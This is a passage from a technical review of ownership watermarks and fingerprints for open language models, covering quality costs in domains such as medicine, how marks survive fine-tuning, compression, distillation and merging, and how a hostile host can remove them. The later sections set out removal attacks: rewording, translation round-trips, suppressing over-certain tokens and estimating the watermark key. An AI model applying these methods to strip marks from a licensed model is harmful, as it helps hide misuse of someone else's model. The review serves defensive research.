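The mathematics version gained an average of 4.9 percentage points and the medicine version 4.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that the mark causes no systematic loss, but they used only 100 questions per benchmark (apparently more for MMLU, whose exact scores are not whole percentages). With 100 questions, two equally good models that get about 60% right can differ by 14 points by chance. Giving both models the same questions reduces this variation somewhat, but a real loss of several points on any one benchmark could still go unnoticed.

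The gains probably come from the training data, which combined a stronger model's answers with ordinary instructions, rather than from the mark. The model marked for medicine improved more on school mathematics than the one marked for mathematics did. All five other fingerprints that Sun and colleagues trained into the same Qwen also raised its ARC score, by one to seven points. The extra training may be masking a small loss in quality from the mark. To isolate the mark's effect, one would have to train another copy on the stronger model's answers without the special closing sentences.

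Sun and colleagues also tested a red-green mark for mathematics, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 0.56 to 0.58. This doesn't refute the five-point loss that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, because the sample is small and the lighter training produced a weaker mark in some models.

The paper describes PROSE's answers as fluent but gives no scores for reading quality. A user would find nothing odd about a single closing sentence, but someone who reads fifty might find the repetition tiresome. A user who asked for only a number would also get a sentence they didn't want.

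### When the domain is the model's purpose

The main defence of these losses in quality is that they stay within one domain, so most users never notice them. This is reasonable for a general chatbot used mostly in English. If 5% of requests to the marked 8-billion-parameter Llama are in French, the fall of 2.08 points on those answers lowers the average score over all requests by only about 0.10. The fall of 0.22 on general instructions, if it applies to everything else, lowers the average by about 0.21, twice as much. That smaller fall may be partly chance, since Gloaguen and colleagues give no margins of error, but all three models showed a fall on general instructions.

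An average of this kind also doesn't show which users get worse answers. The French-speaking users get answers that are two points worse and gain nothing from the mark. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may degrade performance for some users and that the owner needs to consider this carefully.

Confining the mark to one domain protects quality least in a specialist model. If a company sells a medical model and marks it in medicine, nearly every answer carries the mark. The company could choose an unrelated domain, such as French poetry, but then a host who offers only medical advice could avoid the mark by refusing all other questions, and would lose no customers. The domain that a host can't block without losing customers is usually the one in which quality matters most.

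Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked a general model in the medical domain, not a model specialized for medicine. The most detailed evidence on specialized models comes from *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026), which applied five watermarks in the sampling software and tested models on 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams. One of the five was the red-green scheme, with half the vocabulary green. The table compares a general model and a medical one, both with 70 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of the medical model's answers in which the test detected the watermark, checking each answer separately at a false positive rate of 1%.

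| Strength δ | Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy | OpenBioLLM-70B, accuracy | OpenBioLLM-70B, answers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 91.0% | 73.8% | – |
| 1 | 90.0% | 74.9% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 73.4% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 63.2% | 95.9% |

At $\delta=4$, the medical model lost more than ten points, while the general model lost less than one. A second medical model, UltraMedical-70B, did much better under the red-green scheme, falling from 86.6% to 85.2% at $\delta=3$, but it lost over twenty points under the strongest setting of a different scheme, SynthID. Specialist training therefore doesn't always make a model fragile, and the owner has to test the specific combination of model and mark.

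Watermarking also damaged the models' reasoning in ways that accuracy scores did not show. Rieff and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for errors in the explanations, and compared its judgements with a physician's on 650 items. With the red-green mark, the general model Phi-4 lost only 0.7 points of accuracy, but the share of its answers that were correct but contained faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to about 21%. Across the watermarks tested, models wrote *Streptococcus epidermidis* instead of *Staphylococcus epidermidis* and "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels. Gemini and the physician agreed well on invented terms but only moderately on misused real terms, so the figures for misused terms are less certain.

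A watermark can lower accuracy by changing a word that commits the model to a diagnosis. Rieff and colleagues started the model's answers to three exam questions with images using a few chosen words. When those words pointed towards a wrong diagnosis, the unmarked model often recovered, but the watermarked one was more likely to follow them, and its accuracy was 14 to 25 points lower.

An earlier study, *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025), also found harm. With GPT-4o as the judge, watermarking lowered medical text's scores for relevance, coherence and factual accuracy by 11% to 12% on average. Rieff and colleagues consider the study unreliable, partly because it lacks a matched unmarked baseline for measuring invented facts. Hastuti and colleagues suspect that watermarks harm medical terms because those terms are highly predictable. For the red-green scheme,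 this can only partly explain the harm, because the bias has the least effect where the model is nearly certain of the next word and is more likely to change terms that have a few plausible alternatives.

In programming, the effect on quality depends heavily on the type of mark. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that an existing watermark caused a "catastrophic" fall in the diffusion model Dream-7B's programming and mathematics scores, whereas the paper's own design did not. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) uses marks that appear only after a secret trigger. On CodeBLEU, which compares generated code with a reference solution, marked models scored between 0.7281 and 0.7297 and the original 0.7286. Because a triggered mark leaves ordinary users almost entirely unaffected, an owner can infer little from these scores about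 a mark that appears in every program the model writes.

*VertMark* (2026) presents an ownership mark that needs no training and reports almost no loss on language-understanding tasks in medicine, finance and law. Most of the older methods in its comparison caused a noticeable loss, but none of them was a red-green mark. It is still unknown how much a red-green mark degrades contracts or legal opinions, where one wrong word can change an obligation.

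The owner of a specialist model can reduce the harm somewhat by using a weaker mark and pooling many answers. Rieff and colleagues focused on marks strong enough to identify 99% of single answers, which pooling makes unnecessary. At $\delta=1$, OpenBioLLM lost no accuracy, and the test detected 11.4% of its answers. By the same rough calculation as for the pooled tests above, about 15 answers would identify the model nine times in ten. A mark the model has learned is usually weaker than one in the sampler, so the real number would be higher, but asking a thousand questions leaves a wide margin.

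For models that reason before they answer, the owner could also mark only the final answer. Rieff and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B at $\delta=5$. Marking the whole output lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 77.1% and made the output 36% longer, as the model kept rechecking facts it had already settled. When they marked only the final answer, accuracy was 94.1% and the length hardly changed. They applied the mark in the sampler, where software can switch it on when the reasoning ends. An owner who releases the weights would have to train the model to make that switch itself, perhaps with opening and closing tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues did not try this on medical reasoning.

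## Survival under fine-tuning, compression and distillation

People who download an open-weight model usually change it by adding a system prompt, storing the weights with less precision to save memory, or training it further on their own examples. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the four researchers who introduced the French mark, reports that Hugging Face hosts almost 200,000 edited versions of open models. A mark is robust to these ordinary changes, which aren't meant to remove it, if the owner can still detect it afterwards.

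### Marks that cover everything a model writes

The earlier paper tested marks that appear in all of a model's output. The researchers distilled a red-green mark with $\delta=2$ into Llama 2 7B, altered the model in various ways, and had each version write 200-token continuations of 100 news articles. They tested each continuation separately at a false positive rate of 5%. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, calculated as before, of how many texts a pooled test would need to succeed 90% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

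| Change to the marked model | Single texts detected | Estimated texts for a pooled match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 98–99% | 2 |
| Pruning 50% of the weights | 98–100% | 2 |
| LoRA on web text, 2,500 steps | 52% | 7 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 12 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 25 |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 6 |

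Compression barely weakened the watermark. Pruning sets some of the model's weights to zero, but both pruning and quantisation software are designed to keep the model's computations close to what they were, which also preserves the watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary text wears the watermark away because it pulls the model's word choices towards those of unwatermarked text.

The figure for mathematics overstates how well the mark survives, because the researchers measured it on news articles. None of the marks they tested survived in answers to mathematical questions. A mark fades fastest in the kind of text that the fine-tuning covers, which is also the kind that users of the fine-tuned model will mostly request.

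*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* concludes that no existing mark was durable. That is fair for tracing a single text, but an owner who can ask a suspect model many questions is in a much better position, judging by the last column. In *Mark Your LLM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both situations by putting a whole-output red-green mark into Llama 3 8B and then training all the weights on ordinary instructions. The p-value rose from $4\times10^{-11}$ to 0.007 for a single text and from $6\times10^{-667}$ to $10^{-318}$ for many texts together, which is still overwhelming evidence of the mark.

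However, pooling more questions cannot recover a signal that training has completely removed. Continued pretraining, which resumes training on large amounts of raw text, raised the p-value for many texts to 1 in both Llama models that *Mark Your LLM* covers. The mark survived when the same kind of training used LoRA, with a p-value of $3\times10^{-92}$ on Llama 3 8B.

Training a watermark into a model for longer helps it survive fine-tuning, but only up to a point. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* reports an experiment that increased this training from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion for a small GPT-2 model. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the mark was detected in 63% of individual texts, compared with 47% with the shorter training, at a false positive rate of 1%. In a further experiment, models trained for 20,000 steps kept the mark better than models trained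 for longer. Longer training would also be expensive for a large model, and it wouldn't fully protect the mark.

### Adding the mark after fine-tuning

A developer who sells specialised models could add the mark after fine-tuning, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, found this difficult. They tried three ways of producing a marked mathematical version of Llama 2 7B: distilling the mark into a model already tuned for mathematics, tuning a marked model for mathematics, and tuning an unmarked model on marked mathematical answers. In all three cases, accuracy on GSM8K fell almost to zero and the p-value of the test for the mark stayed near 0.5, as it would without a mark.

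They blame the first two failures on the model forgetting one skill while it learns another. The third method had too little good data, because the watermarked answers often contained faulty steps and GSM8K has only about 7,300 training problems, far fewer than the roughly 320,000 samples they think a model needs to learn the watermark.

WAPITI avoids training the specialised model at all. The developer trains the mark into the general base model once, works out how much each weight changed, and adds those changes to the fine-tuned model:

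$$\theta_{\text{tuned}}^{\dagger}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\lambda\,\big(\theta_{\text{base}}^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The dagger denotes a marked model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Chen and colleagues justify the addition by showing that the weight changes from the mark and those from fine-tuning are nearly at right angles, so adding one should barely disturb the other. On Llama 2 7B and Pythia 1.4B, the specialised models kept almost all of their benchmark performance. The detection AUROC was 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen marked text scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 92% of the time.

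They also list WAPITI as having no vulnerability to later fine-tuning, which is much less certain. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* criticises their evaluation for not measuring the mark on text from the specialised model's subject, where marks fade fastest. The right angle between the two sets of changes doesn't show that the mark would survive later fine-tuning either. In that comparison, the model learned mathematics before it was marked, so the training didn't push against the mark as every example does when somebody fine-tunes a marked model on unmarked text.

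WAPITI is useful to an owner who releases several specialised versions of one model, because one round of training is enough for all of them. It can't help against a host who downloads a marked model and fine-tunes it, because the host has no reason to add the mark back.

### The French mark under ordinary changes

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether their French mark survived a wide range of ordinary changes to their three main models. The table shows the number of combinations of model and setting in which all five runs of the standard test succeeded, for the French mark and for the two query-key fingerprints they used as baselines.

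| Change | Combinations | French mark | *Instructional Fingerprinting* | *Scalable Fingerprinting* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Three short system prompts | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| A second watermark in the sampler | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Pruning 20% of the weights | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Pruning 50% of the weights | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
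| Fine-tuning | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The fine-tuning used two general instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, and a set of mathematical problems, OpenMathInstruct, each with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The amount of training was substantial but not extreme, with about 2,400 steps for Alpaca (three passes in batches of 64) and 600 for the mathematical problems.

The second watermark imitates a host who marks their own service's text for unrelated reasons. It does not interfere with the first, because the two keys colour the vocabulary independently. The French mark also survived two leaked GPT-5 system prompts, the instruction "Talk like a pirate", and an instruction to answer only questions about the weather. The last of these presumably turned many replies into refusals.

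In a separate experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which only continues text, using health as the domain. They then trained it for conversation with one pass over Alpaca. The owner's questions now had to use a chat format that was absent from the watermark training, but all five tests on 1,000 health questions still detected the watermark.

These results are strong, but the main tests favoured the mark because French gives the model many choices of words and the fine-tuning sets in the table contain little or no French.

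### Why a French mark may last longer than a general one

Gloaguen and colleagues also compared the French-only mark with a mark on everything the model writes. They trained both into Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, Dolly or OpenMathInstruct, and asked questions in French. The French-only mark remained easier to detect after fine-tuning on each of the three datasets. They call the result surprising and do not establish its cause.

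The most likely explanation is that English fine-tuning data directly counteracts a mark that appears in English, but not one confined to French. Because the two languages share the same weights, undoing the English bias may also remove some of the French bias. Researchers have seen marks fade faster in the subject of the fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.

The loss that keeps the model unchanged on general text may also help the mark survive fine-tuning. It teaches the model to write English without the mark while keeping the mark in French, so later training on English reinforces what the model already does. Gloaguen and colleagues report that this loss slightly improves robustness to fine-tuning, and they left it out when they trained the whole-output mark.

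Alternatively, the whole-output mark may have faded sooner in French simply because the model had learned it less thoroughly there. Both marks were trained for the same number of steps, but French made up only a third of the whole-output mark's training text. A fair comparison would give both models the same amount of French.

### A re-test in mathematics

Sun and colleagues got considerably worse results when they trained this kind of mark into models themselves, with mathematics as the domain. They fine-tuned a marked Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets, using the same settings as the original tests, and tested each resulting model once with 1,000 questions. The table shows their p-values converted to scores, and the threshold is again 3.09.

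| Fine-tuning data | p-value | Score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ | 5.1 | Yes |
| Dolly | 0.00096 | 3.1 | Yes |
| WildChat, French part | 0.0019 | 2.9 | No |
| Alpaca | 0.025 | 2.0 | No |
| OpenMathInstruct | 0.34 | 0.4 | No |

OpenMathInstruct differs from the other datasets here because it trains the model in the marked domain, mathematics. In the original tests, the same dataset was unrelated to the French mark. The other three datasets are mostly outside mathematics, and the mark survived fine-tuning on only one of them, by a tiny margin.

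For a fixed number of questions, the score is roughly proportional to the excess of green tokens. Fine-tuning outside mathematics therefore left about 40% to 60% of the signal, although chance can easily shift each score by 1. If the Alpaca score of 2.0 is typical, the owner would get a match nine times in ten with about 5,000 questions, which would cost around a dollar.

The main problem seems to be that the mark started out weak. With the original recipe, a Qwen2.5-3B model marked in mathematics had a detection rate of 12% for single answers, which would correspond to a pooled score of up to about 36 over 1,000 answers. The pooled score for French would be up to about 110. These are upper limits, because later answers repeat many token pairs, but both are far above the 5.1 that Sun and colleagues started from. A mark with a score of 36 could lose 60% of its signal and still be detected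 easily.

The strength setting doesn't explain the difference, since both groups used $\delta=4$, $\gamma=0.25$ and $k=1$. Both also trained for 2,500 steps and asked 1,000 questions. Other parts of the training differed greatly:

| | Original tests | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | French | Mathematics |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA adapter |
| Sequences per step | 64 | 8 |
| Training text | About 82 million tokens | 1,000 examples, used repeatedly |
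| Examples from the domain | Half of every step | 500 in total |

The small number of examples is probably the most important difference, because the model can learn a token pair's colour only by training on that pair. Five hundred mathematical examples contain only a small fraction of the pairs that will appear in new answers. Mathematics also allows less choice of words than French. LoRA may limit how well the model learns the mark, but neither group tested this by training the same mark with and without LoRA.

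Another possible factor is that English fine-tuning damages a mark in English mathematics more than a mark in French. The health experiment counts somewhat against this, because that mark was also in English and survived training on English instructions. However, that model was fine-tuned for only one pass over Alpaca, and health text offers more choice of words than mathematics does. The most informative missing experiment would be to train a mathematical mark with the full original recipe and then fine-tune the model on Alpaca for three passes.

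Sun and colleagues also tested 19 changes to how their marked models run. The mark passed all of them on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B but failed seven on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Setting on Llama-3.2-3B | p-value |
|---|---|
| No change (passed) | 0.00048 |
| Temperature of 0.4 | 0.049 |
| Greedy decoding (always the most probable token) | 0.0020 |
| System prompt to acknowledge the question | 0.0016 |
| System prompt to advertise a company | 0.052 |
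| System prompt to reason step by step | 0.0072 |
| Pruning 50% of the weights with SparseGPT | 0.0085 |
| Translating the answers to French and back | 0.11 |

The list is less informative about these settings than it appears. The unchanged model scored only 3.3, so a small chance variation was enough to put it below the threshold. Excluding the translated answers, the scores for the unchanged model and the 18 other changes average 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If none of the changes had any effect, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 and put about seven of those 19 scores below the threshold, and six were below it. Some changes even appeared to improve detection, including 4-bit quantisation, which gave a p-value of $1.2\times10^{-5}$.

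Less random sampling may still weaken a mark that is already weak. Under greedy decoding, the mark changes a word only where the learned bias is large enough to lift a green token above the model's first choice. In the first attempt by Sun and colleagues, which used school mathematics problems for training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 4.6 and 3.9 in two runs at a temperature of 0.7, but 2.2 at 0.4 and 2.5 under greedy decoding. In contrast, Gu and colleagues had found that lower temperatures strengthened the signal of a better-learned mark on web text.

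### How other fingerprints fared

The re-test also showed that memorised answers can survive fine-tuning. *Instructional Fingerprinting*, which nearly always failed after fine-tuning in the original tests, survived fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, though with only one or two correct answers out of eight. Chain & Hash survived on two.

CTCC, a fingerprint triggered by a particular relation between successive turns of a conversation, did much better. Sun and colleagues got the trained response in all 95 test conversations after every fine-tuning run. CTCC failed only when they pruned half the weights of the two smaller models. In *Mark Your LLM*, a simple trigger word with a fixed reply survived the full continued pretraining that erased the whole-output watermark. How thoroughly the owner trains a memorised response seems to matter at least as much as memorisation itself.

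PROSE, which marks the structure of a closing sentence, passed every test. After fine-tuning, 87 to 99 of 100 mathematics answers matched a template, as did 87 to 95 of 100 medical answers. Pruning half the weights with one method reduced the medical matches on Qwen2.5-3B to 64, still well above either threshold. Its designers ran these tests, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

### Distillation into a new model

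Distillation is a harder test than fine-tuning because the student never receives the marked model's weights. Sun and colleagues trained each student for three passes on 1,000 answers from a marked Qwen2.5-3B, then tested it for the mark. Across students, they varied how many of the answers were to mathematical questions and how many were to general instructions.

| Mathematical answers in the training data | PROSE matches out of 100 | Red-green p-value |
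|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.038 |
| 5% | 57 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 78 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 82 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 89 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 92 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 93 | 0.013 |

PROSE transferred to the student from only 50 mathematical answers, but the red-green watermark never transferred. None of the four query-key fingerprints transferred either, which is unsurprising because none of the training questions would have triggered them.

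A student model has to learn much less to inherit the sentence-structure watermark than the red-green one. It can pick up one of four sentence structures from a few dozen clear examples. To inherit the red-green mark, it has to learn small preferences among thousands of word pairs, and each answer contains only a few of those pairs. The red-green mark was also weak in the teacher model, which scored only 5.1 over 1,000 answers.

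The experiment shows that a small distillation run doesn't transfer a weak red-green mark, but not what would happen with hundreds of thousands of answers. Gu and colleagues taught a whole-output mark to students through generated text alone, using 640,000 passages from a strongly marked teacher. A company distilling a competitor's model on a large scale could collect that much text. Whether its model would inherit a domain-specific mark probably depends on how many of the answers fall within the domain, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

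### Merging with other models

Model merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them, without further training. It takes little compute to combine models' skills this way, and Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). No published study appears to have tested a domain-specific watermark after merging, so the evidence comes from watermarks on a model's whole output.

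*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* tested merges of a watermarked Llama 2 7B with the unmarked original. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector found the mark in 50% of single texts from an equal merge. This fell to 17% when the marked model made up about 30% of the mixture, and to 4%, no better than chance, when it made up 10%. By the same rough estimate as before, a pooled test would need about 7 texts for the equal mixture and 40 for the one with 30%.

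People more often merge models that all descend from the same watermarked release. Scharff and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning a watermarked Llama-3.1-8B separately for German and mathematics. Fine-tuning alone cut the detection rate for single texts from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the domain each model was tuned for, and to between 28% and 40% in other domains. They then merged the fine-tuned models in different proportions.

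To protect the mark, they train it for merging in advance. At every step, the program picks a random proportion $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 and temporarily mixes the student's weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_M=\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0.$$

It then adjusts $\theta$ so that the mixed model imitates the watermarking teacher, which trains the student's weights to produce the mark even after dilution. With one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, although the mark was no stronger before merging. The merged models also showed the mark more often than either specialised model alone, so merging recovered part of what fine-tuning had removed.

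The training took about three times as many processor-hours as ordinary watermark distillation. An owner could probably use the same technique for a French watermark by mixing the weights before computing the loss on French text. Scharff and colleagues cite the domain-specific method but do not try this combination.

### Reinforcement learning

Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested a domain-specific mark after reinforcement learning, which has the model write answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* also leaves out reinforcement learning, on the grounds that people who modify open models used it much less often than ordinary fine-tuning.

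The nearest evidence, from *Mark Your LLM*, again concerns a mark on all output. After instruction tuning, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where scores reflect people's preferences. The p-value rose from $10^{-318}$ to $2\times10^{-218}$ for many texts, and from 0.007 to 0.02 for a single text. The whole sequence weakened the mark far less than continued pretraining did. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without scoring new ones, had a similar effect.

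One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which already carry the mark, whereas human-written examples steadily train it towards unmarked text. The scoring could still weaken the mark if it penalises clumsy wording, and the French-marked models wrote noticeably worse French.

The amount of later training is a bigger uncertainty. Cursor said that about three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 went into training after the base model. The longest fine-tuning run in the tests of domain-specific marks was a few thousand steps on short examples, so those tests are weak evidence of whether a mark would survive such heavy retraining.

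## Deliberate removal by a hostile host

A host who is breaching the licence has a motive to weaken the watermark deliberately, and can read the papers that explain how it works. Fine-tuning or compressing a marked model for ordinary reasons may also weaken the watermark by accident.

### What the host has and lacks

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues define a hostile host as one that holds the marked model's weights and can run or change them in private without limit. The host knows the owner's method well enough to repeat it, but not the owner's random choices, such as the secret key. It sells access to the model, so the model's answers have to stay useful, and it has no other model of the same quality.

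The last assumption excludes attacks in which the host rewords every answer with a second, equally good model. Nasery and colleagues argue that a host with such a model would have had no reason to take the first one. But rewording an answer takes less skill than working it out, and a small, cheap model might rephrase a medical explanation that it could never have written, so rewriting attacks are worth testing too.

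Nasery and colleagues measure an attack by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of the owner's verification questions whose answers don't show the mark. The normalised utility is the model's average accuracy under attack, relative to its accuracy before, on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. They measured utility on unmarked models, so the figure excludes any loss of quality caused by the mark itself.

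The success rate is calculated per question, which suits a fingerprint made of secret questions. But an attack that makes a red-green watermark undetectable in most individual answers may still fail against the test that pools answers.

### Rewriting, retraining and replying in English

Gloaguen and colleagues ran their own hostile tests on the French watermark. In every one, the 1,000-question test detected the watermark in all five runs on each of their three models.

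Some of these attacks can be used against any fingerprint. GPT-5-mini reworded the owner's questions or the model's answers, or translated them into Chinese and back. In a harder version, a second model did the return translation. Neither of the two baseline query-key fingerprints passed all five runs of the harder version on any model. In the simpler tests, *Scalable Fingerprinting* passed on the smallest model even after GPT-5-mini had reworded the answers, which is puzzling because its test supposedly required exact matches with long trained replies. Either the rewording was very light or the matching was looser than described.

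Other attacks targeted the French mark specifically, and the most effective used a rewriting model that other researchers had built to remove red-green marks. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the owner needed about 50 questions to detect the mark after this rewriting. Since the pooled score grows with the square root of the number of answers, a single rewritten answer had an average score of about $3.09/\sqrt{50}\approx0.44$. If scores scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 1, about 3% of single answers would have had a p-value below 0.01, compared with 1% by chance. By the measure that Nasery and colleagues use, this attack would have succeeded about 97% of the time, but the pooled test still detected the mark.

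Training the model on the French conversations in WildChat, whether with LoRA or full fine-tuning, also weakened the mark but left it detectable. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 100 questions were enough to detect it after full fine-tuning. This training made only one pass over the data, and a determined host could train for much longer.

The host might also try to avoid French. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with a system prompt that required English and, separately, by starting each reply with an English sentence. Most replies to French questions were then in English, but they still carried a weaker mark. The model had evidently learned to produce the mark in response to the language of the question as well as that of its answer. This helps the owner because changing the output language isn't enough to escape the test, but it also means that the mark can appear in English text.

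Rewriting to remove a watermark also lowers the quality of the host's text. *Vaporizer* (2026), a study of attacks on content watermarks, reports that successful removal "invariably degraded" the text's meaning, readability or grammar. In the same discussion, it also says that such attacks can erase the signal without making the text less useful. Both statements can be true only if the damage was often too small to matter to a reader.

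Designers of newer content watermarks are trying to make rewriting less effective. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, consider an attacker who reads the published design and then chooses whether to erase the mark or forge it on other text. Every existing watermark in their comparison failed against this attacker. Their own, KeyedLex, derives its secret choices from the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes little. It lost about half of its signal, so an owner who pools answers would need to ask four times as many questions to compensate. The best alternative lost two thirds, which would require nine times as many. KeyedLex is designed for providers who want to recognise text from their own service, so an owner would first have to find out whether a model can learn it.

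### Four weaknesses in ten fingerprints

Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprints and traced their failures to four weaknesses. Half of the fingerprints have more than one.

| Weakness | How the host exploits it | Fingerprints affected |
|---|---|---|
| The test requires particular words | Suppress the model's most likely reply | 7 |
| The model is unusually certain of the trained reply | Suppress only the suspiciously certain words | 5 |
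| The questions look unnatural | Refuse to answer them | 4 |
| Marked answers share statistical habits | Learn the habits and counteract them | 3 |

The first nine fingerprints failed almost completely. The attack success rate was 94% for EditMF, which teaches the model invented facts about fictitious novels, and 100% for the other eight, including *Instructional Fingerprinting*, *Scalable Fingerprinting* and Chain & Hash. These rates slightly overstate the attacks' success. When the test accepted the right word anywhere in the reply, the rate was 95% for Chain & Hash and about 90% for FPEdit. Utility fell by less than 6% for Chain & Hash and by about 10% for FPEdit.

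The second weakness is hard to repair. An owner could train the secret answers less firmly so that the model's certainty no longer reveals them, but ordinary fine-tuning erases weakly trained answers first. A red-green mark avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model being certain of any word. It has the fourth weakness instead, because every marked answer uses the same key and so contains some evidence about which words the key favours.

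### An attack that learns part of the key

Nasery and colleagues trained the domain-specific mark into a 1-billion-parameter Llama, using healthcare as the domain and the original work's default settings. Then, acting as a hostile host, they attacked the mark. They compared the marked model's word probabilities with those of another model to estimate which words the key makes more likely after common English words, and made those words less likely in every answer.

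Nasery and colleagues tested 100 healthcare questions with 200-token answers, and counted the mark as present if an answer's p-value was below 0.01. The attack succeeded on 65% of the questions, with utility at about 92% of normal. It raised the median p-value of an answer from around $10^{-11}$ to around 0.05. They conclude that the scheme is more secure than the memorised kind and call it a promising direction.

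Two features of the experiment probably helped the host. The host could compare the marked model with an unmarked one from the same Llama family. A real host would often have a less suitable model for comparison, especially if the owner marks every model in a family before releasing any. The owner also used the shortest context, $k=1$, so the green list depended only on the previous word. Longer contexts would give the host far more lists to estimate, but models learn marks that use them poorly.

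However, this was a first attempt at the attack, and it covered only common words. A better estimate of the key would let the host remove more of the watermark for the same loss of quality.

### What a 65% success rate leaves for the owner

If 65 of 100 answers fail to show the mark, 35 still have a p-value below 0.01. An unmarked model should produce about one such answer in 100. Assuming that the answers are independent, the probability that an unmarked model produces 35 or more is

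$$\sum_{i=35}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\,0.01^{i}\,0.99^{100-i}\approx 6\times10^{-44}.$$

Six such answers would be enough for a match at a false positive rate of 0.001, so the host would have to hide the mark in at least 95 of the 100 answers to avoid a match by this simple count.

The answers are not fully independent, since a key that happens to favour common word pairs would raise all their scores together. But even if the chance rate for a particular key were 10% instead of 1%, the probability of 35 or more would be only about $10^{-11}$.

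The median p-values support the same conclusion. A p-value of $10^{-11}$ corresponds to a score of 6.7 and a p-value of 0.05 to a score of 1.6, so the attack removed about three quarters of the signal in a typical answer. If the average score were 1.6, the rough calculation used earlier for unaltered models implies that an owner would need about eight answers to detect the watermark nine times in ten. For the standard test of 1,000 questions to fail even half of the time, the host would have to remove more than 98% of the signal, bringing the average score below about 0.1. Repeated phrases make the real margin smaller, though hardly by enough to change the outcome.

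All of this is calculated, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that checks it. Nasery and colleagues mention that the owner could combine several questions to strengthen the evidence, but they report no test of this, and the 2026 version of the original work doesn't include their attack among those it tests. The experiment would take little work, since the answers already exist and only need to be joined and tested once. The closest evidence comes from the rewriting model described above, which left a much fainter signal in each answer but still didn't escape detection by the pooled test.

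The pooled test counts each pair of tokens only once, which should also favour the owner. The host's estimates are best for common words, and common words account for a smaller share of distinct pairs than of running text. Pairs that begin with rarer words, which the attack left alone, therefore count for more in the pooled test than in a test of one answer.

The calculation would no longer apply if the host suppressed the favoured words enough to eliminate the total excess of green tokens. But the host can't measure the excess without the key, so it may suppress them too much. The answers would then contain fewer green tokens than an unmarked model would be likely to produce. An owner who had decided in advance to test for both an excess and a deficit could treat either as evidence, with half of the false positive rate assigned to each.

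### Whether the mark leaks out of its domain

The attack depends on leakage, meaning traces of the mark in text outside its domain. A host who doesn't know the domain can learn the key only if the mark appears in text they happen to generate. Published results on leakage seem to contradict each other.

Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of the mark outside mathematics in the test described earlier, where a Qwen model watermarked in that subject answered 1,000 questions on each of three others. They describe training this model without the loss that keeps other subjects unchanged. If that is accurate, the result is stronger than it first appears, because nothing in the training discouraged the mark from spreading. But the description may be a mistake, because elsewhere in the same section they credit that loss with making the mark harder to discover.

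When Nasery and colleagues gave their healthcare-watermarked Llama only a single common English word and let it write freely, close to 35% of the texts had a p-value below 0.01.

The sensitivity of the tests can't explain the difference. If 35% of single texts pass that threshold, the average score is about 1.9, and a pooled test on 1,000 of them would score around 60. Even a leak a tenth as strong would have scored about 6, twice what a match requires. The Qwen model in the first experiment therefore really did leak much less under those conditions. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

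| | No leakage found | Leakage found |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Marked domain | Mathematics | Healthcare |
| Text tested | Answers to questions on other subjects | Free writing without a question |
| Test | One pooled test per subject | Each text separately |

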